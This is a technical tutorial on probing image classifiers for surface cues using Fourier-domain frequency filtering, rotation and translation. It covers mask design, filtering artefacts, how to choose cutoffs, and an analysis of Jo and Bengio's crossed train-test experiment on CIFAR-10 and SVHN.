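# Testing Image Classifiers with Frequency Filtering, Rotation and Translation

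## What the tests do and the Fourier ideas they need

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for each label from the picture's pixel values and predict the label with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the scores favour the right labels on a large set of labelled pictures. Researchers then measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on a test set of pictures held out of training. This work often uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 classes.

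Frequency filtering, rotation and translation are ways to check what an image classifier's high test score depends on. An experimenter alters the test images in a way that wouldn't change a person's answer, then measures how much accuracy falls.

### Why a good test score can mislead

Training and test images usually come from the same dataset, split at random. Testing on the held-out images reveals whether a network has memorised its training images, but not whether it relies on a surface cue, because a cue found throughout the training images will also be found in the test images. A surface cue is a statistical feature of the images that predicts the label in that dataset but isn't part of what makes the object what it is.

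In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the positions no longer matched the labels. Rules based on shape, on position and on the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would all have fitted the training pictures, and testing on pictures of the same kind can't show which one the network learned.

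Similar failures occur in less artificial cases. Classifiers that recognise cows on grass can fail on a cow on a beach. One network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. A difference between training and test images, such as scans coming from a new hospital, is called a distribution shift.

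Classifiers can also learn cues that are far harder to see than grass, such as traces of image compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the ImageNet training photographs with 22 different settings of JPEG, the common image format, and varied how strongly each class was tied to one setting, from zero to 100%. They trained a network at each strength, then classified test photographs by comparing the network's internal features with those of labelled examples. As the tie grew stronger, accuracy rose on test photographs with the same link between class and compression, but fell on the original test photographs, where only weak ties did no noticeable harm. Anyone using only the first test set would have chosen the network most dependent on compression. Unmodified ImageNet also has a slight correlation between class and compression, which measures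 0.047 on a scale where the strongest artificial version measures about 1.

Newer networks still have this problem. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) starts from the observation that modern classifiers can reach high benchmark accuracy by relying on texture or background cues that fail under distribution shift.

### Tests that leave the label alone

Altering the existing test pictures is faster than collecting new photographs, and it makes the cause of a drop in accuracy easier to identify. New photographs differ from the old ones in many ways at once, but altered pictures keep the same objects and labels, so any drop in accuracy comes from the alteration.

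Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into requirements for safety-critical vision software. Under these requirements, a change that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the software's either. This can mean that accuracy on the altered pictures must be at least as high as on the originals (correctness-preservation), or that the predictions must stay the same, right or wrong (prediction-preservation).

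The second version doesn't need labels. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and *Using Metamorphic Relations to Verify and Enhance Artcode Classification* (2021) presents it as a way to test programs whose correct output is hard to establish. If a classifier gives different labels to two pictures that a person would label the same, at least one of its labels is wrong, and the experimenter doesn't have to know which.

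What makes an alteration suitable? Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, were, as far as they knew, the first to use frequency filtering for this purpose, and they set three conditions:

1. People still recognise the object, almost exactly as well as before.
2. The altered dataset has qualitatively different image statistics.
3. Accuracy changes measurably. A network trained on either version of the dataset should show a non-trivial gap in accuracy between the original and altered test sets.

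The first condition is an empirical claim about people, and Jo and Bengio support it with sample pictures rather than an experiment. They applied it when they left out MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because filtering made the digits very hard to recognise. Hu and colleagues measured how much change people tolerate, using about 2,000 participants and eight alterations, including frost, added noise and defocus blur. Rotation and translation weren't among the eight, so those tolerances don't apply to them.

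The second condition matters because a classifier can pass a test by using a surface cue that the alteration left in place. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* that ImageNet classifiers depend on small sets of frequencies, mostly tied to texture. These frequencies still help on unfamiliar test sets that keep the texture, but they hurt on sketches and cartoons.

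The third condition is odd because it makes a drop in accuracy part of what counts as a good test. An alteration that every network handles well doesn't qualify, even though that result is evidence in the networks' favour. The condition has a sensible motive, since a test that every network passes can't be used to rank them. But an experimenter who tries ten alterations and keeps the two that reduce accuracy has learned less about the classifier than those two results suggest. It is safer to choose the alteration by the first two conditions, before looking at accuracy, and to report the alterations that had no effect as well. Jo and Bengio list only the first two conditions when they restate the method in their conclusion. Their largest gap was about 28 percentage points, but whether a gap of that size means the network never learned the concept is a separate question.

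### The Fourier transform of a picture

The Fourier transform provides a way to define the "fine detail" that a filter removes. *Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) explains that the transform rewrites a signal as a weighted sum of sine waves. For a picture, each wave is a grating, a pattern of soft light and dark stripes covering the whole image. Each grating has a spacing, a direction, an amplitude (the contrast of the stripes) and a phase (the position of the stripes). Adding the right gratings together reproduces the original picture exactly.

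For a picture $X$ that is $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is

$$\hat{X}[k,l]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{WH}}\sum_{m=0}^{W-1}\,\sum_{n=0}^{H-1}e^{-2\pi i\,(km/W+ln/H)}\,X[m,n]$$

Here $X[m,n]$ is the brightness of the pixel in column $m$ and row $n$. The exponential is a grating with $k$ cycles across the picture and $l$ cycles down it. The formula multiplies the picture by that grating, pixel by pixel, and sums the results. The sum is large when the picture contains stripes of that spacing and direction. Each $\hat{X}[k,l]$ is a complex number whose magnitude is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. Together, these numbers form the spectrum, and the squared amplitude at a frequency is the power at that frequency. A colour picture has three spectra, one per colour channel.

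This work measures spatial frequency in cycles per image. One cycle across the image is one broad light band and one broad dark band. A cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel, so a 32-pixel image can hold at most 16 cycles along each axis and about 22.6 diagonally. The indices in the formula run up to 31, but those above 16 repeat lower frequencies, with the stripes counted in the opposite direction. Researchers usually rearrange the spectrum so that zero frequency, the image's average brightness, is at the centre. Frequency then increases with distance from the centre, so broad shapes and shading lie near the middle and fine detail lies further out.

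How fine a detail a given number of cycles describes depends on the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and high, so the finest horizontal or vertical detail it can hold is 16 cycles. In a 224-pixel image, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, the limit is 112 cycles, and 16 is fairly coarse.

In photographs, power falls roughly as one over the square of frequency, so a grating with twice as many cycles has, on average, about a quarter of the power. The exponent varies between measurements. It was 1.81 for a classic set of photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, which Batterman and Woodward (2025) discuss in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, and 2.0 for patches of a savanna photograph in *Multiscale relevance of natural images*. The typical slope quoted in *Behavioral techniques for controlling visual stimuli to modulate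 visual processing* corresponds to an exponent of about 2.4 for power. Torralba and Weiss (2026) show in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* that CIFAR-10's average power also falls with frequency. Batterman and Woodward attribute the law to the fact that brightness changes slowly within objects of every size and jumps at their edges.

If the power in a 32-pixel image followed an exact inverse-square law, the frequencies within 4 cycles of the centre would hold a little over half of the power within 16 cycles, leaving out average brightness. They make up only about a sixteenth of the frequencies in that larger disc. This is why an experimenter can delete a large part of the spectrum and still have a recognisable picture.

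The law is not limited to nature photographs. Koch, Denzler and Redies (2010), in *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art*, found similar behaviour in art, cartoons and comics. They also found that the finer structure of the two-dimensional power spectrum partly separates categories of image, without recognising what any picture shows. This means the spectrum can itself be a surface cue.

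### What shifting and rotating do to the spectrum

The discrete Fourier transform treats an image as one tile of an endlessly repeating pattern, so the natural way to translate it is a circular shift, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Shifting by $a$ columns and $b$ rows multiplies each $\hat{X}[k,l]$ by $e^{-2\pi i(ka/W+lb/H)}$. This factor has magnitude one, so the shift changes the phases but not the amplitudes.

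When an image shifts sideways, gratings with more cycles across it move by a larger fraction of a cycle. If an image 32 pixels wide moves one pixel to the right, the grating with one cycle across, which carries broad shapes, moves by only a thirty-second of a cycle. The grating with 16 cycles across, which carries the finest detail, moves by half a cycle, so its light stripes land where its dark stripes were.

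Rotating a picture rotates its spectrum by the same angle, a rule listed in the course notes *Fourier Properties* (2001). A grating of five cycles keeps its five cycles but points in a new direction. The rule is only approximate for real photographs, partly because their opposite edges rarely match. This mismatch creates a seam when the image is treated as a repeating pattern, and the seam adds high frequencies to the spectrum, according to another set of course notes, *Lecture 12*.

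Each type of test changes an image's Fourier spectrum differently. Filtering removes some of the amplitudes. A circular shift changes the phases but not the amplitudes. A rotation rotates the whole spectrum about its centre, without changing the total power at each distance from the centre.

If $g$ is the transformation applied to an image $x$, and $f$ is the classifier or a stage inside it, invariance means $f(g(x))=f(x)$. For example, the label "cat" stays the same when the cat moves to the left. Equivariance means $f(g(x))=g(f(x))$, the form used in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), so the internal representation transforms in the same way as the image. The standard example is a convolutional layer, which slides one small filter over the whole image and records the response at each position. Shifting the image three pixels also shifts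 the map of responses three pixels, except at the edges. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) treats invariance as the special case in which the representation doesn't change. A label-preserving test requires only the final label to be invariant.

Complete invariance to circular shifts is easy to get. Azulay and Weiss (2018) point out in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that any classifier whose output depends only on the power spectrum has this invariance for every image, including kinds not in its training data. Torralba and Weiss describe a small network that computes such a representation. Its first layer applies sine-wave filters, and the network then squares their responses and averages them over the image to get the power at each chosen frequency.

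Such a classifier would do very well on the circular-shift test but could still be very bad at recognising objects, because it discards all the phases. Fractal noise has random phases and power that falls off with frequency much as a photograph's does, yet it looks nothing like a photograph. Torralba and Weiss see no reason to expect the power at an arbitrary set of frequencies to be particularly useful for recognition. The classifier could also fail the other tests, because filtering changes the power spectrum directly and rotating an image rotates its spectrum. Averaging the power over all directions at each distance from the spectrum's centre would remove the dependence on rotation too, but it would discard still more information about the picture.

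## How to filter an image by spatial frequency

A filtered image is the original picture with some of its gratings removed or weakened. Making one takes five steps:

1. Apply the discrete Fourier transform to each colour channel separately. A 32-pixel colour image gives three spectra, each with 32 × 32 = 1,024 complex numbers. Each of these numbers is a mode, which stands for one spacing and direction of stripes.
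2. Rearrange each spectrum so that zero frequency is at the centre. In a 32 by 32 spectrum it lands in row 16, column 16, counting from zero.
3. Multiply the spectrum, entry by entry, by a mask of the same size. A 1 in the mask keeps a mode, a 0 removes it, and a value in between weakens it.
4. Undo the rearrangement, apply the inverse transform and keep the real part of the result.
5. Bring the pixel values back into the range the classifier expects, usually 0 to 1. The simplest way is clipping, which turns every value below 0 into 0 and every value above 1 into 1.

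The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) fits the first four steps into three lines of Python. Forgetting the rearrangement is an easy mistake. It leaves zero frequency in a corner of the spectrum, so a centred mask meant to keep the low frequencies keeps the highest ones instead. The textbook's example of a grating with 12 cycles is a good test, because the brightest point in its spectrum should appear 12 places from the centre.

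The fourth step keeps only the real part because the inverse transform can return complex numbers, which a classifier can't take as pixels. In the spectrum of a real-valued image, each mode has a partner on the opposite side of the centre, with the same amplitude and the opposite phase. A mask that treats both partners alike gives back a real-valued image, apart from rounding error. Other masks leave an imaginary part, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) discard in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

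### Two masks on a 32-pixel image

Jo and Bengio used a radial mask and a random mask. The radial mask keeps every mode within a radius $r$ of the centre:

$$M_r[i,j]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sqrt{(i-W/2)^2+(j-H/2)^2}\le r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The filtered image is $X_{\text{radial}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathcal{F}(X)\circ M_r)$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform with zero frequency moved to the centre, $\circ$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $M_r$ is a mask of radius $r$. The radius was set to 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits photographed from the street. Images in both datasets are 32 by 32 pixels.

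A radius of 11 keeps 377 of the 1,024 modes (about 37%), while a radius of 4.25 keeps 61 (about 6%). Rounding 4.25 down to 4.2 would remove the four modes with three cycles in each direction, which lie 4.24 from the centre.

These masks keep a much larger share of the picture's power than of its modes. Suppose power falls exactly as one over the square of frequency, and we count only frequencies from 1 to 16 cycles, leaving out the average brightness and the corners of the spectrum. A thin ring at distance $f$ from the centre contains a number of modes proportional to $f$, each with power proportional to $1/f^2$, so the ring's total power is proportional to $1/f$. The rings from 1 to $r$ add up to a total proportional to $\ln r$, so a mask of radius $r$ keeps a share $\ln r/\ln 16$ of the power. Each doubling of the radius therefore adds a quarter of the total power. The table applies this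 formula to the radii used by Jo and Bengio and by Wang and colleagues, who also worked with CIFAR-10.

| Radius | Used by | Modes kept | Share of modes | Idealised share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wang and colleagues | 49 | 5% | 50% |
| 4.25 | Jo and Bengio, SVHN | 61 | 6% | 52% |
| 8 | Wang and colleagues | 197 | 19% | 75% |
| 11 | Jo and Bengio, CIFAR-10 | 377 | 37% | 86% |
| 12 | Wang and colleagues | 441 | 43% | 90% |
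| 16 | Wang and colleagues | 795 | 78% | 100% |

The formula treats the spectrum as continuous. Summing the same law over the discrete modes gives slightly higher shares, about 88% for radius 11 and 60% for radius 4.25. The shares in real photographs will differ from both the formula and the sum, so it is better to measure them on the dataset itself.

The random mask drops each mode with probability $p=0.1$, wherever it lies in the spectrum:

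$$\Pr\big(M_p[c,i,j]=0\big)=p,\qquad \Pr\big(M_p[c,i,j]=1\big)=1-p$$

Here $c$ is the colour channel. Jo and Bengio drew the mask once, with a different pattern for each channel, and applied it to every image in the dataset. On average it removes about 102 modes per channel. Every image therefore has the same gaps in its spectrum, and a network trained on the dataset can adapt to them.

The formula is applied to each mode separately, so it often drops a mode and keeps its partner, which gives the filtered image an imaginary part. Jo and Bengio don't report what they did with this imaginary part. If they discarded it, both modes in such a pair would end up at half their amplitude. About 18% of modes would be halved and only 1% removed completely, which is a much milder filter than the description suggests. Dropping modes in pairs avoids the problem.

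The mask can also change an image's colours, because it can drop the zero-frequency mode, which sets a channel's average brightness. With three channels, there is a 27% chance that at least one loses its average. This may be one cause of the colour distortions that Jo and Bengio noticed with some of their random masks. A result from a single random mask could be peculiar to that mask, so an experimenter should draw several and report the spread of results.

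### Choosing the shape of the mask

The mask that selects which frequencies to keep can be a circle or a square. A circular mask treats every direction alike, which is useful if the study also rotates images, because filtering and then rotating gives the same result as rotating first, apart from interpolation and edge effects. A square mask keeps higher frequencies along the diagonals than along the axes. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) used square masks. For low-pass filtering on CIFAR-10, the mask was 15 modes wide and kept 225 modes, up to 7 cycles per image along each axis and almost 10 along the diagonals.

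The argument for square rings is that the spectrum is square. In a 32 by 32 spectrum, 229 modes (22%) lie in the corners, outside the largest circle that fits. Circular rings that extend into the corners cover only some directions. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) uses square rings for this reason, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) also uses a square ring, to confine added noise to one band. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) instead keeps circular rings and leaves out the corners when training networks to be equally sensitive to every band. A circular high-pass mask that removes everything within radius 11 keeps 647 modes, more than a third of them in the corners.

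A square high-pass mask can remove fine vertical and horizontal stripes along with the broad shapes. Yin and colleagues define high-pass filtering as keeping a square centred on the highest frequency, where the stripes are fine both across and down the image. This removes a cross along the two axes of the spectrum. Their high-pass filter for CIFAR-10 has a width of 31, which keeps 961 modes. The 63 it removes are those with no cycles across or no cycles down, including the finest vertical stripes the image can hold. Subtracting a low-pass mask from 1 gives a high-pass mask that keeps everything the low-pass mask removes.

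**Sharp or smooth edge.** A sharp mask removes the unwanted band completely but causes ringing, faint ripples beside strong edges in the picture. A Gaussian mask falls off gradually and doesn't ring. A Butterworth mask lies in between:

$$H(\rho)=\frac{1}{1+(\rho/r)^{2n}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance from the centre, $r$ is the cutoff distance at which amplitude falls to half, and $n$ sets how steeply the mask falls. *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026), a paper on telling whether an image was in a network's training data, uses this mask for low-pass filtering.

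A mask with a smooth edge lets through some of the frequencies it is meant to remove. This leakage is worst in high-pass filtering because low frequencies are so strong. At a quarter of the cutoff, a Gaussian high-pass mask still passes about 4% of the amplitude, while a Butterworth mask with $n=2$ passes 0.4%. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), networks trained to tell which dataset a picture came from still did well on Butterworth high-pass images at strict cutoffs, probably because some of the low frequencies had leaked through.

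The choice of edge can reverse a result. In *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images* (Perfetto, Wilder and Walther, 2020), people viewed filtered photographs of six kinds of scene. With a sharp edge, they recognised low-pass images better than high-pass ones. With a Gaussian edge, they recognised high-pass images better, presumably because of leakage. Butterworth masks produced no clear difference, and Perfetto and colleagues recommend using one with $n=2$. Testing a classifier with both a sharp and a smooth mask takes little compute, and a result that appears with only one of them is probably due to the filter.

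Low-pass filtering shows how much a classifier depends on fine detail. It is also the easiest kind of filtering to defend as label-preserving, because people are used to blurred pictures. High-pass filtering leaves outlines and texture. A band-stop mask removes a ring of frequencies and keeps those on either side, which helps locate the frequencies a classifier depends on. Rings of equal width are hard to compare because the inner ones hold much more power. Rings that each span a doubling of frequency, such as 4 to 8 and 8 to 16 cycles, have roughly equal power under the inverse-square law, though the outer ring in that example has about four times as many modes.

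Setting a frequency band to zero leaves a gap in the image's spectrum that no ordinary photograph has. If accuracy then drops, the cause could be the missing information or the unfamiliar gap. Luo avoided this gap in an experiment on STL10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, by filling the removed band with the same band from other, randomly chosen training images. One version of the training set kept each image's own frequencies below a normalised cutoff of 0.3, and the other kept those above it.

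Refilling has a drawback too, because the borrowed band usually comes from an image of another class and can carry evidence for the wrong label. A classifier that relies on that band may then do worse than it would with the band set to zero. Luo also compared zeros, random noise and borrowed bands in a method for scoring how much a classifier uses each band, and judged the results rather similar. But the examples cover only two networks, so anyone who refills a band should still report the result with zeros as well.

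### What can go wrong, and how to check

A sharp mask causes ringing because multiplying the spectrum by it is equivalent to blurring the image with a kernel whose ripples never fully fade. At a clean, straight edge, the filtered brightness overshoots by about 9% of the height of the step. The ripples are about one cycle of the cutoff frequency apart, or roughly 3 pixels for radius 11 and 7.5 pixels for radius 4.25. A classifier may react to these ripples as well as to the missing detail. Jo and Bengio also saw artefacts in their filtered images, and judged that on CIFAR-10 they mostly fell in the background.

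Overshoot also pushes some pixels outside the range from 0 to 1. Clipping them changes the image in a way that no mask describes and puts some power back into the band the mask removed. The share of pixels clipped and the power in the removed band after a second Fourier transform of the finished image show whether this matters. Saving the images can also put power back into that band. Eight-bit files round every pixel, and JPEG adds compression traces, which Stojnić and colleagues showed networks can learn as cues. Saving floating-point arrays instead avoids both problems.

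High-pass filtering causes a more serious problem because it removes the zero frequency, which holds the image's average brightness. The filtered image then averages zero, and many of its pixels are negative. Clipping it turns those pixels black, which destroys much of the detail the filter was meant to isolate and adds new low frequencies. Perfetto and colleagues added the original average back before clipping, and a classifier test should do the same.

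Even with the average restored, a high-pass image is mostly flat grey. Under the idealised law, removing everything within 11 cycles of the centre of a 32-pixel spectrum leaves about 14% of the power, and so about 37% of the contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values). Most classifiers normalise their input with a fixed mean and standard deviation computed from ordinary images. The high-pass image therefore reaches the network with much lower contrast than the training images, which alone may reduce accuracy.

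Experiments with people show that this effect can be large. Perfetto and colleagues had 21 participants sort briefly shown scenes into six categories, so guessing would be correct about 17% of the time.

| Images shown | Correct, contrast left as filtered | Correct, contrast equalised |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass | 17.3% | 53.9% |
| Low-pass | 48.6% | 52.3% |

To equalise contrast, the correction subtracts the filtered image's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by the original's standard deviation and adds the original's mean. Without this correction, the experiment would seem to show that fine detail is useless for recognising scenes.

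*Interaction between central and peripheral vision* left contrast unequalised, on the grounds that equalising it can impair the intrinsic properties of filtered images. Weak contrast is a real property of fine detail in photographs. Leaving contrast as it is tests what a classifier gets from fine detail at its natural strength, while equalising tests whether it could use that detail if the detail were stronger. Among classifier studies, Wang and colleagues rescaled their high-frequency images to the usual pixel scale before training on them, while Yin and colleagues normalised theirs to display them. Since the choice can decide the outcome, a study should report results for both versions.

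Another artefact arises because the filter treats opposite edges of the picture as adjacent. A low-pass filter, for example, smears a bright sky at the top into the dark ground at the bottom. Mirroring the picture at its borders before filtering and cropping it afterwards reduces this artefact.

A few checks catch most programming errors. A mask of all ones should return the original image. A low-pass image and its matching high-pass image should add up to the original before clipping. Running the test set through the whole procedure with the all-ones mask should leave accuracy unchanged. If it doesn't, the code is altering the images in some other way.

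### Cutoffs, resolution and resizing

A radius of 11 is 69% of the highest frequency along an axis in a 32-pixel image, but only 10% in a 224-pixel image, where fewer than 1% of the modes fall within that radius. The equivalent radius in the larger image is 77. *EffGS* (2026), a paper on rendering three-dimensional scenes, sets the limits of its frequency bands as positions on the frequency grid and notes that they depend on resolution in the same way.

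Cycles per image is the better unit for questions about the object, since a dog that fills the frame has the same broad outline at any resolution, while a fraction of the highest frequency is better for questions about detail at the scale of single pixels. *The Shape of Events* gives its bands as fractions of π, where π stands for the highest frequency. Half of π is 8 cycles in a 32-pixel image and 56 in a 224-pixel one. Yin and colleagues used low-pass cutoffs that differ between datasets by both measures. Their masks reach 7 of 16 cycles along each axis for CIFAR-10 and 22 of 112 for ImageNet, so the ImageNet filter keeps more cycles but a smaller fraction of the range.

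Studies of human vision often give spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, so the equivalent in cycles per image depends on how large the picture looks to the viewer. One cycle per degree was 39 cycles per image for Perfetto and colleagues and 30 in *Interaction between central and peripheral vision*. Multiplying a cutoff from such a study by the width of the picture in degrees converts it to cycles per image.

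Shrinking an image also low-pass filters it, and this can go unnoticed. Earlier researchers had found that Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, made unusually human-like errors, and some suspected that this was because it had learned to generate images. But Imagen first shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which can hold at most 32 cycles per axis, while the 224-pixel originals hold up to 112. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) shows that shrinking or blurring the input of an ordinary classifier largely explains the effect. The best Gaussian blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, which is equivalent to a frequency mask that halves the amplitude at about 17 cycles per image.

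For the same reason, filtering should come after all resizing and cropping, directly before the classifier's input normalisation. If a classifier shrinks every image to 64 pixels, a low-pass filter applied earlier with a cutoff of 40 cycles will appear to do nothing. Cropping lowers the cutoff because the crop contains less of the scene. For example, a cutoff of 32 cycles in a 256-pixel image becomes 28 after cropping to the central 224 pixels.

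Repeatedly halving an image is also a crude way to build a series of filters, because it gives only a few cutoffs, while a mask allows any cutoff in between. *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* points out that five halvings reduce a 32-pixel image to a single pixel, which carries only a colour.

### Choosing a cutoff by measuring recognition

The test needs a cutoff that removes as much as possible while people can still recognise the object. The sound way to find it is to test people. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) provides a workable design, with eight strengths each of low-pass and high-pass filtering. In a controlled laboratory, five or six observers per experiment saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut off further visual processing. They then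 clicked on one of 16 categories, so guessing would score 6.25%.

An experimenter can plot human accuracy against the cutoff and choose the strongest filter that keeps accuracy within a small, preset margin of accuracy on unfiltered images. Both accuracies should be measured under the same conditions, because brief viewing alone causes mistakes. Participants in the contrast experiment of Perfetto and colleagues got 89.4% of unfiltered scenes right. No participant should see the same picture both filtered and unfiltered, since the clear version reveals the answer.

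The result holds only for the labels and viewing conditions used. Geirhos and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes into 16 everyday categories because people naturally say "dog" and not the name of a breed. Finer distinctions depend on higher frequencies (*Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies*, 2017), so a cutoff that leaves enough detail to tell dogs from cars may remove too much to tell apart ImageNet's many dog breeds. Wolff and colleagues note that at 200 milliseconds human vision behaves roughly like a low-pass filter, so people may miss fine detail in a short test that they would use if they could look for longer.

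Another approach is to choose the frequency bands at random on each trial. *Affective and contextual values modulate spatial frequency use in object recognition* did this with images of objects, using frequencies from 0.5 to 128 cycles per image. Over many trials, comparing the bands that led to correct answers with those that didn't shows which frequencies people use. This takes more trials than testing a few cutoffs, but the results can also guide the choice of a band-stop mask.

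Jo and Bengio did not measure any of this and relied on their sample pictures to justify the radii they chose. They also found that networks trained on filtered images did almost as well on unfiltered images as networks trained on unfiltered images, and took this as a sign that filtering had changed little of what people perceive. This is weak support because it concerns what networks can use, and the test is meant to find out whether networks and people use the same information.

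For CIFAR-10 their judgement is plausible. Wang and colleagues also thought the low-frequency images looked almost identical to the originals, based on examples at a radius of 12. The SVHN setting needs testing with people more, because at 4.25 cycles per image the narrowest remaining stripe is almost four pixels wide, and the whole picture, including the background, is only 32 pixels across.

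## Accuracy on filtered images, with and without retraining

Filtering a dataset produces a second version, so an experimenter has to choose which version to train on and which to test on, and this choice determines what the experiment measures.

Filtering only the test images shows whether a trained network depends on the frequencies that the filter removes. This takes no training, so it works even on a network that someone else trained. But accuracy may drop either because the removed band holds information about the label that the rest of the image lacks, or because the network was trained only on unfiltered images and never learned to use the remaining frequencies, even though they hold enough information.

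Training and testing a new network on filtered images shows how much information about the label survives the filter. The training and test images are of the same kind, so unfamiliarity can't explain a low score. But the result is weak evidence about networks trained on unfiltered images, since they may use other frequencies.

A crossed design involves training one network on each version of the images and testing every network on every version. It covers both cases above and adds the reverse one, in which a network trained on filtered images is tested on the originals. Training takes most of the time. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a new network for every filter setting, at one to six hours each on a single graphics processor. Testing an existing network on one more filtered set usually took a few minutes.

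Combining the designs makes it possible to split a drop in accuracy by cause. Let $A(s,t)$ be the accuracy of a network trained on version $s$ and tested on version $t$, where $o$ is the original and $f$ the filtered version. Then

$$\underbrace{A(o,o)-A(o,f)}_{\text{total drop}}=\underbrace{A(o,o)-A(f,f)}_{\text{remains after retraining}}+\underbrace{A(f,f)-A(o,f)}_{\text{recovered by retraining}}$$

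The drop in accuracy that remains after retraining estimates how much label information the filter destroyed, at least for that kind of network and training method. The accuracy that retraining recovers comes from information that was still in the picture but the ordinary network didn't use.

### Jo and Bengio's crossed experiment

Jo and Bengio applied the radial and random masks described in the previous section to CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so they had three versions of each dataset: unfiltered, low-pass and randomly masked. Their classifiers were residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, making very deep networks trainable. They trained a 92-layer and a 200-layer network on each version separately and on all three together. This gave 16 trained networks across the two datasets, each tested on three test sets.

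The table gives the percentage of test images that the 200-layer networks got wrong. The test gap is the difference between a network's best and worst results across the three test sets, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Trained on | Unfiltered | Low-pass | Random mask | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unfiltered | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 | 18.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 | 10.74 |
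| CIFAR-10 | Random mask | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 | 28.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 | 1.88 |
| SVHN | Unfiltered | 1.88 | 8.31 | 2.42 | 6.43 |
| SVHN | Low-pass | 3.56 | 4.90 | 4.77 | 1.34 |
| SVHN | Random mask | 2.95 | 9.85 | 1.96 | 7.89 |
| SVHN | All three | 1.94 | 4.87 | 2.06 | 2.93 |

On CIFAR-10, low-pass filtering the test images lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 18.15 points. A network trained on low-pass images had an error rate on them only 1.85 points higher than the ordinary network's on unfiltered images. Retraining therefore recovered the other 16.30 points, so very little of the drop came from missing information. The SVHN filter was much harsher, with a radius of 4.25 instead of 11. It lowered accuracy by only 6.43 points, but 3.02 of those points remained after retraining, so nearly half of the drop came from detail that the filter destroyed.

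The results are also asymmetric. Removing the high frequencies badly hurt a network trained with them, but restoring them did not hurt a network trained without them. The network trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 even did slightly better on unfiltered images (6.35% error) than on the kind it had trained on (7.07%). The size of the change can't explain the asymmetry, because the same band, with the same power, is removed in one case and added in the other. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang take the result to mean that networks can do without high-frequency patterns but come to depend on them when they are available, which fits the numbers. The slight improvement on unfiltered images may have a simpler cause, since those images lack the ringing that a sharp mask adds and could be easier to classify.

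Training without high frequencies didn't make the network robust in general. The network trained this way had an error rate of 17.09% on randomly masked images, compared with 11.26% for the ordinary network. Training on randomly masked images raised the error on low-pass images from 23.37% to 34.19%. One possible reason is that the mask damaged some of the few strong low-frequency modes, which made the many weak high-frequency ones more useful by comparison. The experiment used only one random mask per dataset, so it can't confirm this.

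Training on all three versions nearly closed the CIFAR-10 gap, from 18.15 points to 1.88. On each test set, the combined network came within 0.4 points of the network trained on that version alone, so learning one version didn't interfere with learning another. The SVHN gap stayed at 2.93 points, which is about what the lost detail accounts for. The combined training set was three times as large, and on CIFAR-10 the network also made 120 passes through it instead of 100, so the training conditions weren't quite equal. Jo and Bengio doubted that this training taught the networks more than a superficial robustness to the filters in the mix. They didn't check this directly by testing the combined networks on a filter outside the mix.

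Depth made little difference:

| Trained on | CIFAR-10 gap, 92 layers | CIFAR-10 gap, 200 layers | SVHN gap, 92 layers | SVHN gap, 200 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 20.21 | 18.15 | 6.46 | 6.43 |
| Low-pass | 11.54 | 10.74 | 2.17 | 1.34 |
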